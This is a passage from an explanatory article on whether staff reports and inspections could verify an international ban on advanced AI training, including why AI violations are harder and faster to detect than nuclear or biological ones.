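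This argument is most convincing for existing companies that have declared themselves to the inspectors. It is less convincing for a secret government project, which could recruit people who think that losing to a rival is more dangerous than losing control of a machine. A ban might even make such people easier to recruit. Scher guesses that making advanced research illegal would cut the effort devoted to it by 90 to 99 per cent. Those who carried on would be unusually committed or have a government's support, and so would be less likely to report one another.

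A report about AI may also be harder to confirm. Inspectors can find particles of enriched uranium in a building years after the work stopped, but a chip that has finished a banned training run looks like any other chip. The model itself could fit on a few hard drives. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the new methods behind two leading models took fewer than eight advanced chips to develop. One or two people could do such work in an office, although testing a method at large scale takes many more chips. Advocates can reply that large runs leave computer records and that devices attached to the chips could provide others. Those records would make staff reports more useful, but Baker and colleagues say the technical checks still need substantial research before states could rely on them.

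AI violations can also happen much faster. Vladimir Pasechnik exposed the Soviet biological programme after 17 years, and his information was still valuable. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance each year that someone who knows about a banned training run will report it. A report would be almost certain within 17 years, but the chance is only about 17 per cent within the 100 days that a large run might take, and afterwards the government can copy the finished model and hide it. Annual interviews would often come too late to stop such a run, so inspectors would have to interview the relevant staff every few weeks.
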